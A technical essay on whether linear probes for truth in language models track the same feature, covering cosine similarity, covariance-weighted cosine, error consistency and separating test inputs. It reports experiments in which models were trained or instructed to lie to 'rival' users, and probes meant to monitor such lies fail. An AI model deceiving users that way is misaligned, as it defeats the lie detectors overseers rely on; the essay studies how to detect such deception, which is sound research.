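Low cosines are also common among probes deliberately trained for the same task. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes to detect toxic text, each on 500 examples from the same distribution, and found an average cosine of 0.25 between them. This average alone doesn't establish the study's conclusion that the probes learned substantially different decision boundaries, though the conclusion may be right. If every probe had a cosine of 0.5 with one common vector and differed from it only by independent noise, pairs of probes would have an average cosine of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If that noise lay mostly in directions along which activations barely vary, the ten probes would still give nearly the same answers. Comparing the probes' scores on one set of texts would be enough to check this.

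### Near-parallel probes for different features

The opposite error is possible too. Now suppose activations have three coordinates. The first barely varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The third is 1 for statements that most people believe and −1 for the rest. Consider two probes:

w = (10, 1, 0)
v = (10, 0, 1)

The inner product of w and v is 100, and each vector has a length of √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Yet w measures truth and v measures popular belief. The shared weight of 10 makes the cosine high but contributes only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the standard deviation of each score, whereas truth or belief contributes 1.

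The correlation between the two probes' scores depends on the dataset. Suppose truth and belief are each evenly split between 1 and −1, so each has variance 1. If they agree on 90% of statements, their covariance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The first coordinate adds 0.01 to the covariance of the scores and to each variance, so the correlation is 0.81/1.01, or about 0.80. If truth and belief are independent, only the shared first coordinate contributes to the covariance, and the correlation drops to 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. The cosine is 0.99 in both cases because it depends only on the weights.

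| Probes | Data | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | truth in both coordinates | 0 | 0.99 |
| (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) | truth and belief agree on 90% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) | truth and belief independent | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ordinary fitting can produce something like a weight of 10 on a nearly constant coordinate. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to how much its coordinate helps to reduce errors, so weights on nearly constant coordinates stay close to their starting values. If two probes start from the same large random weights, they can keep a large shared component unrelated to their tasks. Starting the weights at zero, or adding a penalty that shrinks unused weights, largely prevents this, but doesn't solve the problem of orthogonal copies.

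### How strange the geometry can get

These examples have two or three coordinates, but Garg and colleagues prove that similar arrangements exist in a layer that stores many features, only a few of which are active on any one text (Proposition 9). For any small number δ, there is an arrangement in which linear probes recover every feature to within a chosen error, even though each feature's probe vector has a cosine of at most about δ with its representation vector, the direction in which the feature moves activations. In the same arrangement, the probe vectors of any two features have a cosine of at least about 1 − δ, and so do their representation vectors.

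The construction starts from a collection of nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, one vector cᵢ for each feature and two spare vectors p and q. Feature i then gets

representation vector: aᵢ = cᵢ + λp
probe vector: bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

where λ = √(1/δ − 1). Every representation vector contains the same large piece λp, which makes them nearly parallel, and every probe vector contains the same large piece λq. But p and q are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ, so these large pieces have almost no effect on what the probes read. The inner product of bᵢ with aᵢ is about 1, and with another feature's representation vector aⱼ it is about 0.

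With two features, four exactly orthogonal directions and λ = 3, the arrangement fits in a small table.

| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Popular belief | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

A statement that is true but not widely believed has the activation (1, 0, 3, 0). The truth probe gives it a score of 1 and the belief probe a score of 0, both correct. A statement that is both true and widely believed has the activation (1, 1, 6, 0), and both probes give it 1. Yet the two probe vectors have a cosine of 9/10, while the truth probe has a cosine of only 1/10 with the representation vector for truth. The probes have a high cosine because they share a large weight on the fourth coordinate, which is 0 in every activation and so never affects a score. In the earlier case the coordinate was nearly constant, and here it is exactly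 constant.

Garg and colleagues also show what rules such arrangements out. For a probe to recover its feature to within an error ε, the inner product of bᵢ and aᵢ must be at least 1 − ε. Their cosine is this inner product divided by the product of their lengths. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, the cosine is therefore at least (1 − ε)/γ². Proposition 11 combines this bound with a limit on the similarity between different features. For any two features i and j,

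cos(bᵢ, bⱼ) ≤ εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

and the same limit applies to their representation vectors. If γ is 1 and ε approaches 0, probe and representation vectors must coincide, and different features must have orthogonal vectors. Under those conditions the ordinary cosine would be a reliable guide.

The guarantee weakens quickly as vectors get longer. With γ² = 1.1, which allows lengths up to about 1.05, and a negligible ε, probes for different features can have a cosine of up to 0.42. Every vector in the table has a length of √10, which raises the limit to 0.995 and excludes almost nothing. People also usually rescale probe vectors to a length of 1 before comparing them, which discards the lengths the guarantee depends on. Proposition 9 shows that strange arrangements are possible, though it gives no reason to think that training produces them. A high cosine between two probes therefore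 can't by itself establish that they read the same feature.

### Choosing a different way to measure angles

Cosine similarity depends on the choice of inner product, so a better choice might make it more useful for comparing probes. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt the ordinary inner product. A language model stores an unembedding vector for each token it can output. To predict the next token, it takes the inner product of its last-layer activation with each of these vectors and turns the results into probabilities. If we multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every activation by 10, the inner products and predictions stay the same. But the angle between the unembedding directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) grows from 45 degrees to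 84 degrees, because (1, 1) becomes (1, 10). The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it has the same value for both sets of angles.

Training may still favour some angles. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. This may explain why ordinary cosines often seem meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that the cosine between a particular pair of probes is.

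Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product by what it should achieve. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. A word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman are one such pair: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which any two causally separable concepts have orthogonal vectors. To find one, they assume that learning one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary says nothing about a separable concept's value. This leads to

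⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The assumption doesn't single out this formula. It leaves one free parameter per dimension, and Park and colleagues have no principle for setting these parameters, so they set them all to 1.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in the model LLaMA-2, estimating each concept's direction by averaging the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as those to do with verb forms or with languages.

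*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that near-orthogonality under this inner product is almost automatic. The formula amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. If the vocabulary were no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Any concepts built from separate sets of tokens, even meaningless ones, would then be orthogonal too. Real vocabularies are much larger, but random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In the 2,048-dimensional model used in the critique, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.022.

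The critique supports this with experiments on the closely related case of concepts that form hierarchies, such as kinds of animal. Categories filled with unrelated objects showed the same orthogonality as real ones, and so did categories computed from an untrained model's random unembedding vectors. Joy and sadness also looked orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues also judge that such observations weakened the original evidence. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) computed causal inner products for 28 pairs of languages in three models. They acknowledged that whitening alone can make directions nearly orthogonal, so they looked at which pairs were not orthogonal and found that the overlaps followed known relationships between languages.

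For probes, too, a causal inner product near zero is weak evidence that the two track different features, since nonsense concepts produce the same result, but a value well above chance needs an explanation. A more basic problem for truth is that the method needs single tokens that differ only in the concept, and as the critique points out, it isn't clear how to define truthfulness that way. The theory also covers only a model's last layer.

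### Weighting directions by how much activations vary

In both toy cases the ordinary cosine fails because it takes no account of the activations. The covariance-weighted cosine brings them in. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations in some dataset, which lists how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Then

cos_C(w, v) = wᵀCv / √(wᵀCw × vᵀCv)

This quantity has a simple meaning. The two probes give an activation h the scores w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d and v₁h₁ + … + v_d h_d. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of their terms, so the covariance of the scores is

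Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) = wᵀCv

The two probes' scores have covariance wᵀCv and variances wᵀCw and vᵀCv. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the covariance-weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the dataset used to compute C.

In the example of orthogonal copies, C has 1.01 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the formula gives 1/1.01, the correlation of 0.99 found earlier. In the example with truth and belief, it gives 0.80 or 0.01, depending on the data. Scoring the texts with both probes and correlating the two lists of scores gives the same number without computing C, which for 8,192 coordinates has more than 33 million distinct entries.

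The covariance-weighted cosine also avoids the problem that Park and colleagues raised about angles. If we rescale the activations and adjust the weights to compensate, the probes give the same scores, so the correlation between those scores doesn't change. This method is compatible with Park and colleagues' causal inner product, even though only theirs inverts a covariance, because the two use different covariances. The causal inner product uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary, which is fixed for each model. The covariance-weighted cosine uses the covariance of the activations on chosen texts, so its value can differ between datasets.

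Reports should therefore name the dataset used for each value. A correlation of 0.80 between the truth and belief probes applies to texts where truth and belief usually coincide. The correlation on texts where truth and belief differ is far more informative about whether the probes track the same feature.

Accuracy alone also raises the correlation between two probes' scores. Suppose a dataset has equally many true and false statements, and each probe scores the true ones higher by an average of four standard deviations, measured among statements with the same label. If the scores within each label are normally distributed, each probe has an AUROC of about 0.998. Even if the probes' remaining variation is completely independent, the labels contribute 4 to the covariance of the scores and 4 to each variance, while the independent variation adds 1 to each variance, so the correlation is 4/5,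 or 0.80. One of the probes could be tracking belief, if everyone's beliefs about these statements happened to be correct. A high correlation on ordinary labelled data therefore partly reflects the accuracy that made both probes candidates in the first place.

### Predicting whether a probe transfers

Face recognition researchers were using the covariance-weighted cosine by 2003, under the name Mahalanobis cosine, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* brought it to truth probes in February 2026. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (June 2026), Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested it much more widely and explained why it works. They wanted to know how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another, the target. They fitted a reference probe to the target data and measured the covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes, with C also computed from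 the target data.

Their theory uses two numbers. The first, s, is the gap between the average scores that the transferred probe gives to true and to false statements in the target data, divided by the standard deviation of its scores among statements with the same label. The second, z, is the same ratio for the best possible linear probe on that data, which serves as the reference r. If the target has equally many true and false statements, then

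cos_C(w, r) = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

The proof takes a few lines. Let m be the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and P the covariance within each class, averaged over the two classes. With equal classes, the total covariance is C = P + ¼mmᵀ. A classical result identifies the best linear probe as r = P⁻¹m, so Pr = m and mᵀr = z². Write σ for the within-class standard deviation of the transferred probe's scores, so that wᵀm = sσ. The three parts of the cosine are then

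wᵀCr = sσ(1 + z²/4)
wᵀCw = σ²(1 + s²/4)
rᵀCr = z²(1 + z²/4)

and dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives the result.

When z is large, the expression simplifies to s/√(4 + s²). If the transferred probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, its AUROC also depends only on s and equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Both quantities rise steeply near s = 0 and level off at similar rates as s grows, so a plot of the AUROC against the expression is nearly a straight line. Its slope at s = 0 is 1/√π, or about 0.564.

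| Gap s | Covariance-weighted cosine, large z | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To check this on real activations, Ying and colleagues used ten datasets about truthfulness, six about classifying people or texts by gender, and eight general language benchmarks. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the others in the same domain. They used half of each target dataset to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure AUROC. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC explained by a linear fit on each similarity measure.

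| Model and data | Covariance-weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Same model and data, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.42–0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

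The covariance-weighted version predicted transfer better in every setting. On the general benchmarks, the ordinary cosine had almost no linear relationship with how well a probe transferred. A version that needs less computation, because it uses only each coordinate's own variance, also did badly. Its R² fell to 0.44 on truthfulness in the 70B model and to 0.002 on the general benchmarks. In the example of orthogonal copies, this version would give a similarity of 0, because only the covariance between the two coordinates shows that they carry the same signal.

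The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. When z is large, the reference probe's scores are almost a copy of the labels, and s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels. The law then relates two measures of how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. In the experiments z always exceeded 20, and it reached several hundred on the truthfulness data, whereas a gap of only 2.3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95. Much of this is probably due to overfitting, because Ying and colleagues computed z on the same half of the data they used to fit the reference. For the 70B model, that half had at most about 2,000 texts for fitting 8,192 coordinates. The law explains why similarity to a reference goes with good transfer, but it doesn't show that a probe which transfers well reads the feature through the same direction as the reference, or that the target's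 labels stand for truth rather than belief.

The near-linear law also depends on conditions, and Ying and colleagues checked what happens when each one fails. If C contains only the variation within each class, the cosine becomes exactly s/z, which doesn't level off the way AUROC does, and R² on the truthfulness data drops from 0.98 to 0.83. If the reference is a mean-difference probe, R² drops to 0.79. Many published truth probes are mean-difference probes, which can lie far from the best linear separator.

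The other two failures come from the target data, and Ying and colleagues demonstrated them with simulations. When even the best probe separates the classes poorly, the slope of the line depends on z. The slope is about 0.25 at z = 1 and 0.40 at z = 2, so datasets of different difficulty fall on different lines, and a single line through all of them had an R² of 0.67. When one class is rare, the factor ¼ in the formula becomes π(1 − π), where π is the share of true statements, and the line gets steeper. With shares ranging from 50% down to 0.4%, R² was 0.84. This would affect a probe that monitors for rare lies. In all these cases, the covariance-weighted cosine, computed with the total covariance, is still the correlation between two probes' scores, but its linear relationship with AUROC no longer holds.

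Predicting transfer also requires labelled target data to fit the reference probe, and anyone with those labels could compute the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method such as CCS could supply the reference without labels. But a CCS probe may have learned some other consistent feature, such as the opinions of a character in the text, and similarity to it would then predict agreement with that character. Comparing two fitted candidates is much easier because it requires only activations from texts on which they might differ, without a reference probe or labels.

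## Comparing the predictions of two probes

Two probes that read the same feature should give the same answers when run on the same statements. But two accurate probes will agree on most statements even if they read different features. Two probes can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so if each is right on 95% of statements, they must agree on at least 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of statements and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. An agreement of 91% is therefore only half a point higher than independent errors would produce.

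### Correcting for accuracy

To compare image classifiers with people, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It expresses agreement as a share of what is possible beyond chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Truth probes choose between only two answers, so two probes that are both right or both wrong have given the same answer, and c_obs is the rate at which they agree. A κ of 1 means that the probes always agree, and a κ of 0 means that they agree as often as they would if their errors were independent.

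If two probes are each 95% accurate and agree on 99% of statements, κ is (0.99 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.085 / 0.095, or about 0.89. The next table gives other values for a test of 1,000 statements on which each probe makes 50 errors.

| Agreement | Errors the probes share | Error consistency κ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 90.5% | 2.5 (expected by chance) | 0 |
| 95% | 25 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 45 | 0.89 |
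| 100% | 50 | 1 |

Error consistency uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, and applies it to whether each answer was right. If we instead apply it to the answers "true" and "false", and half the statements are true, chance agreement is only 50%. Two probes with independent errors that agree on 90.5% of the statements then get (0.905 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81, which looks like strong agreement even though the probes have only their accuracy in common.

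*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, responding independently the rest of the time. Two equally accurate probes would therefore have a κ of 0.89 if the second copied 89% of the first's successes and failures.

κ is least useful when probes make few errors. It is undefined if both probes are perfect, and 0 if exactly one is, however accurate the other is. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can be. If one probe is 99% accurate and the other 95%, κ is at most 0.32. It reaches that value when the better probe errs only where the worse one does, so that they agree on 96% of statements, compared with 94.1% expected by chance.

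Small tests also make κ very noisy. On 200 statements, two probes with 95% accuracy make ten errors each. If they share nine of them, κ is 0.89, and if they share eight, it is 0.79. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the statements and keeping both probes' answers to each statement together. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. Harder statements reduce the noise because the probes make more errors on them.

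Even when κ is estimated precisely, errors that both probes inherit from the language model can raise it, although the probes have found different features. These errors come from gaps or mistakes in what the model has learned. For example, if it has learned that Toronto is the capital of Canada, a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief will probably both get that statement wrong. Leaving out statements that the model gets wrong when asked directly should remove many of these shared errors.

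A low κ is also ambiguous. It doesn't imply that two probes track different features, even though Geirhos and colleagues take zero error consistency to imply that two systems don't use the same strategy. In the earlier example, an activation stores truth in two coordinates, each with its own independent noise. If truth is 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.61, a probe on either coordinate is wrong about 5% of the time. The two probes' errors are independent, so κ is 0, although both probes track truth and no other feature.

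### Taking confidence into account

Like ambiguity and discrepancy, error consistency treats near-ties at the threshold as full conflicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a version of error consistency that uses probabilities instead of answers, in order to measure how far language models make the same mistakes. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. The formula for κ stays the same, and for true-or-false questions its two ingredients become

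c_obs = average of [ p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ]

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two probes assign to the correct answer on a given statement, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are their averages over all statements. The quantity c_obs is how often the probes would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities.

If two probes assign probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to a statement's correct answer, the statement contributes 0.4998 to the average in CAPA, almost the same as the 0.5002 it would contribute if both had assigned 0.51. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 give the same hard answer but contribute only 0.51, because only one of them is far from 0.5. If every probability is 0 or 1, CAPA for two-way questions is identical to error consistency.

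CAPA can be well below 1 even when two probes are identical. Goel and colleagues show that it reaches 1 only when the probabilities are certain. Suppose a probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on 90% of statements and 0.1 on the rest, and we compare it with an exact duplicate. The average probability of the correct answer is 0.82, c_obs is also 0.82, and c_exp is 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.705. CAPA is then (0.82 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about 0.39, whereas κ would be 1 if we used hard answers.

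Before we can call a CAPA value low, we need to know the value each probe gets when compared with itself. The probabilities also need to be calibrated, since a probe whose fitting method produces probabilities too close to 0.5 will look less similar to every probe. For raw scores, a simpler alternative is to compute the correlation separately among true statements and among false ones, so that the labels don't raise it.

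### When two probes never disagree

Sometimes the probes give the same answer to every statement in the test. If their true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n independent statements is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the probes never disagree in the test, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons for complications that haven't happened yet in a series of more than 30 operations, and credits it to Hanley.

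If two probes agree on all 1,000 test statements, the 95% upper limit on their disagreement rate is about 0.3%, or 3/n, where n is the number of independent statements. If the 1,000 statements are 100 facts, each worded ten ways, the limit may be closer to 3%. Checking many pairs of probes also raises the limit. Twenty probes form 190 pairs, and to be 95% confident about all of them at once, we can allow each pair only a 190th of the 5% risk. The limit for each pair then becomes about 8/n.

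The limit also applies only to the kind of input tested. Suppose one statement in 500 concerns a popular misconception, and a truth probe and a belief probe disagree on all of those statements and no others. A random test of 1,000 statements has about a 14% chance of containing no misconceptions, in which case the probes agree perfectly. If the dataset consists of city locations, it contains no misconceptions, so adding more statements of that kind would not reveal the disagreement.

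If two features coincide on every test input, perfect probes for them make identical predictions. Neither the measures described so far nor ambiguity or discrepancy can then distinguish the features, because that requires inputs on which the features differ.

### Building separating inputs

The comparison starts with a list of things other than truth that a supposed truth probe could be tracking. Schouten and colleagues mention how commonly people hold a belief and what a person named in the text would think. Others are what the user expects to hear, what the task tells the model to answer, and how fluent or likely the text is. For each one, the researcher then writes some cases where it would suggest that a false statement is true and others where it would suggest that a true statement is false.

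| Possible meaning | True, but the rival meaning calls for "false" | False, but the rival meaning calls for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Widely believed | Goldfish can remember things for months. | Humans use only a tenth of their brains. |
| Expected by the user | "Canberra", after the user has said that Sydney is Australia's capital | "Sydney", after the same remark |
| Prescribed by the task | "Paris is in France", after an instruction to answer falsely | "Paris is in Spain", after the same instruction |
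| Fluent or likely | The right answer, after several examples with wrong answers | A wrong answer, after the same examples |

On cases where truth and the rival meaning give opposite labels, a probe that ranks the cases by truth has an AUROC of 1, and one that ranks them by the rival meaning has an AUROC of 0. A value near 0.5 may mean that the probe tracks neither, or that it tracks both and the two cancel out.

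It helps to add ordinary cases in the same format, where truth and the rival meaning agree. If a probe does badly on those too, the format may be the problem. In one test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a truth probe fitted on bare statements reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on chat answers, while a probe fitted on the same statements in a chat format reached 0.90.

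The hardest part is making sure that the true and false cases differ only in truth. The work of von Klinski and colleagues shows how easily another difference can arise. They had three language models answer factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The true answers came after the assistant's instructions and the false ones after the character's, so a probe could get every label right from the instructions alone. To prevent this, they placed both answers after the character's instructions.

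After the change, two probes that had looked interchangeable gave different results. One, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Its training examples came from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, so there too the label could be inferred from the instructions. The other, the DolusChat probe, was trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt. The table gives both probes' AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B, including on three further tests that von Klinski and colleagues built, each setting truth against a single rival.

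| Test | Did-You-Lie probe | DolusChat probe |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own instructions | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Both answers after the character's instructions | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| The false answer is the more likely one | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| The false answer matches a character's private belief | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The false answer obeys a formatting instruction | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The probes look the same in the top row. The second row separates them sharply, but it doesn't isolate the role of the instructions, because the true answers there were also less likely and followed the instructions less closely. The probe that held up in that row failed almost completely in the last one, where the model had to put its answer in square brackets and only the wrong answer did so ("[11]" as opposed to "(13)" for 7 + 6). Deciding whether two probes have found the same feature usually takes more than one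 family of inputs that could separate them.

Formatting tests like this can introduce their own shortcut. If the instruction always asks for square brackets, a probe can fail the test by detecting the shape of the brackets rather than whether the instruction was followed. Asking for round brackets in half of the cases would rule that out. More generally, we can vary a nuisance property at random so that it is unrelated to truth, match the cases on it, or subtract whatever it predicts from the scores. A quick final check is to train a classifier on surface properties alone, such as length and word counts. If it can tell the true cases from the false ones, a probe could be using those properties to do the same.

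A probe fitted to correctness may instead track the model's own opinion of its answer, a possibility that is easy to overlook. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested for this using cases where the two disagree. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models, kept a right and a wrong one, and asked the model whether it believed each of them. The cases of disagreement were right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Lu fitted a mean-difference direction to right and wrong answers in mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, and vice versa. Although the direction was fitted using only correctness labels, in all eight comparisons it tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs for that ordering of 0.57 to 0.87.

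Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and for self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred between the two subjects much better than the correctness direction, and the gap remained after Lu removed the part of the scores that answer length and likelihood could predict. The sample includes only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use. But it does show that labelling answers by correctness doesn't guarantee that a probe reads correctness.

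A list of rivals is never complete. In Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe had nearly perfect AUROCs on all three single-rival tests, but an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

### A game that separates truth from the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) provides the clearest demonstration so far, using a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. The letters and their meanings change with each prompt, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

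With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a truth probe fitted to ally trials has the same labels and weights as a probe fitted for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. No amount of ally data can show whether the probe tracks the true bit or the prescribed answer, because these two interpretations lead to different predictions only for rivals.

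With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Switching the labels from the true bit to the prescribed answer swaps the two groups that AUROC compares, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. If the probe scores 0.006 as a detector of truth, it scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

After reinforcement learning had taught Gemma-2-9B to play a game with allies and rivals, the model lied to rivals on every trial in the evaluation. At its final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes fitted to ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

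In Gemma, the two probes ranked the rival trials in almost exactly opposite orders, even though their cosine was clearly positive. They are therefore not a single direction with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine close to −1. In four reward-trained models, the final-layer cosine was between 0.53 and 0.59, which corresponds to angles of 54 to 58 degrees. At layer 4, near the input, it was above 0.9 in all four.

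Aliasing leaves it unclear what a probe measures, and the results differed between models. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer every time, whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on these models' ally trials still ranked rival trials mostly by truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. No one could have predicted this difference from the ally data.

In a related experiment without reinforcement learning, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted an ally probe under one of them. The frozen probe had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials under the other fourteen. Refitting the probe for each wording gave AUROCs of 0.080 to 1.000. Someone who saw only the refitted values might think that some wordings had changed how the model represented truth.

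For one wording, the frozen and the refitted probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so they agreed on all of them. With roughly 150 trials, the 3/n rule would put their rate of disagreement below about 2%. But on rival trials the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, so the 2% limit applies only to ally trials.

Freezing a probe isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu also tested a version of the game where the model must work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In one model, a frozen probe fitted to ally and rival trials with stated bits scored an AUROC as low as 0.282 on this version, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. It is best to report results for both frozen and refitted probes.

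The probes fitted to both kinds of trial had about 700 training examples and the ally probes about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The success of the probes fitted to both kinds therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The records also don't include those probes' AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so we can't confirm that a single probe works for both audiences.

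A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe may just read a copy that the model has carried along. The version with two numbers partly addresses this by making the model infer the bit. In an instructed Gemma model, the inferred bit was undetectable up to layer 16 and perfectly readable by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But that model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73% of the time. Three attempts to train the full deceptive policy on this harder version failed.

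The experiments also don't show whether the model uses the bit that the better probe reads. Jayabahu steered along the directions, but pushed towards one answer on every trial, so the results can't distinguish use of the true bit from a general bias. Ablation didn't settle the question either, because new probes could still recover the bit afterwards.

### Reversed scores and lost information

A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 still detects something closely tied to the truth, but the relation is the reverse of the one in the fitting data. For example, reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.006 into 0.994. If the model had stopped representing the bit, every probe would score around 0.5.

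Reversing the sign is still the wrong remedy, because the reversed probe would be right about rivals but wrong about allies. Choosing the sign separately for each audience requires knowing which one is present. In this game the true bit depends on both the prescribed answer and the audience, but no weighted sum of the two can express it. A linear probe that is right for both audiences must therefore use other information in the activations.

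Pooling all trials can make a probe whose predictions reverse look like one that doesn't detect truth at all. Suppose the prescribed answer is true with allies and false with rivals, each group makes up half the trials, and a probe outputs exactly the prescribed answer. Its AUROC for truth is 1 among allies and 0 among rivals, but 0.5 over all trials, the same as chance. A comparison should therefore report separate results for inputs where the two candidate features differ and inputs where they agree.

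Even a genuine score of 0.5 shows only that this one probe fails on the new kind of input. Testing whether the information is gone requires fitting a new probe with labels from that input. If the new probe also stays at chance, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. For example, in the two-number version of the game, probes at layer 16 perfectly decoded which number was larger and which rule applied, but not the bit that those two facts together determine.

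### When separating inputs are missing

Deciding whether two probes differ takes fewer labels than deciding which one tracks truth. If we can write inputs on which truth and a rival meaning probably give different answers, we can run both probes on them even without labels. If the probes disagree on these inputs much more often than refits of the same probe do, they aren't interchangeable on inputs of that kind. Labels are more useful afterwards, for deciding which probe to trust.

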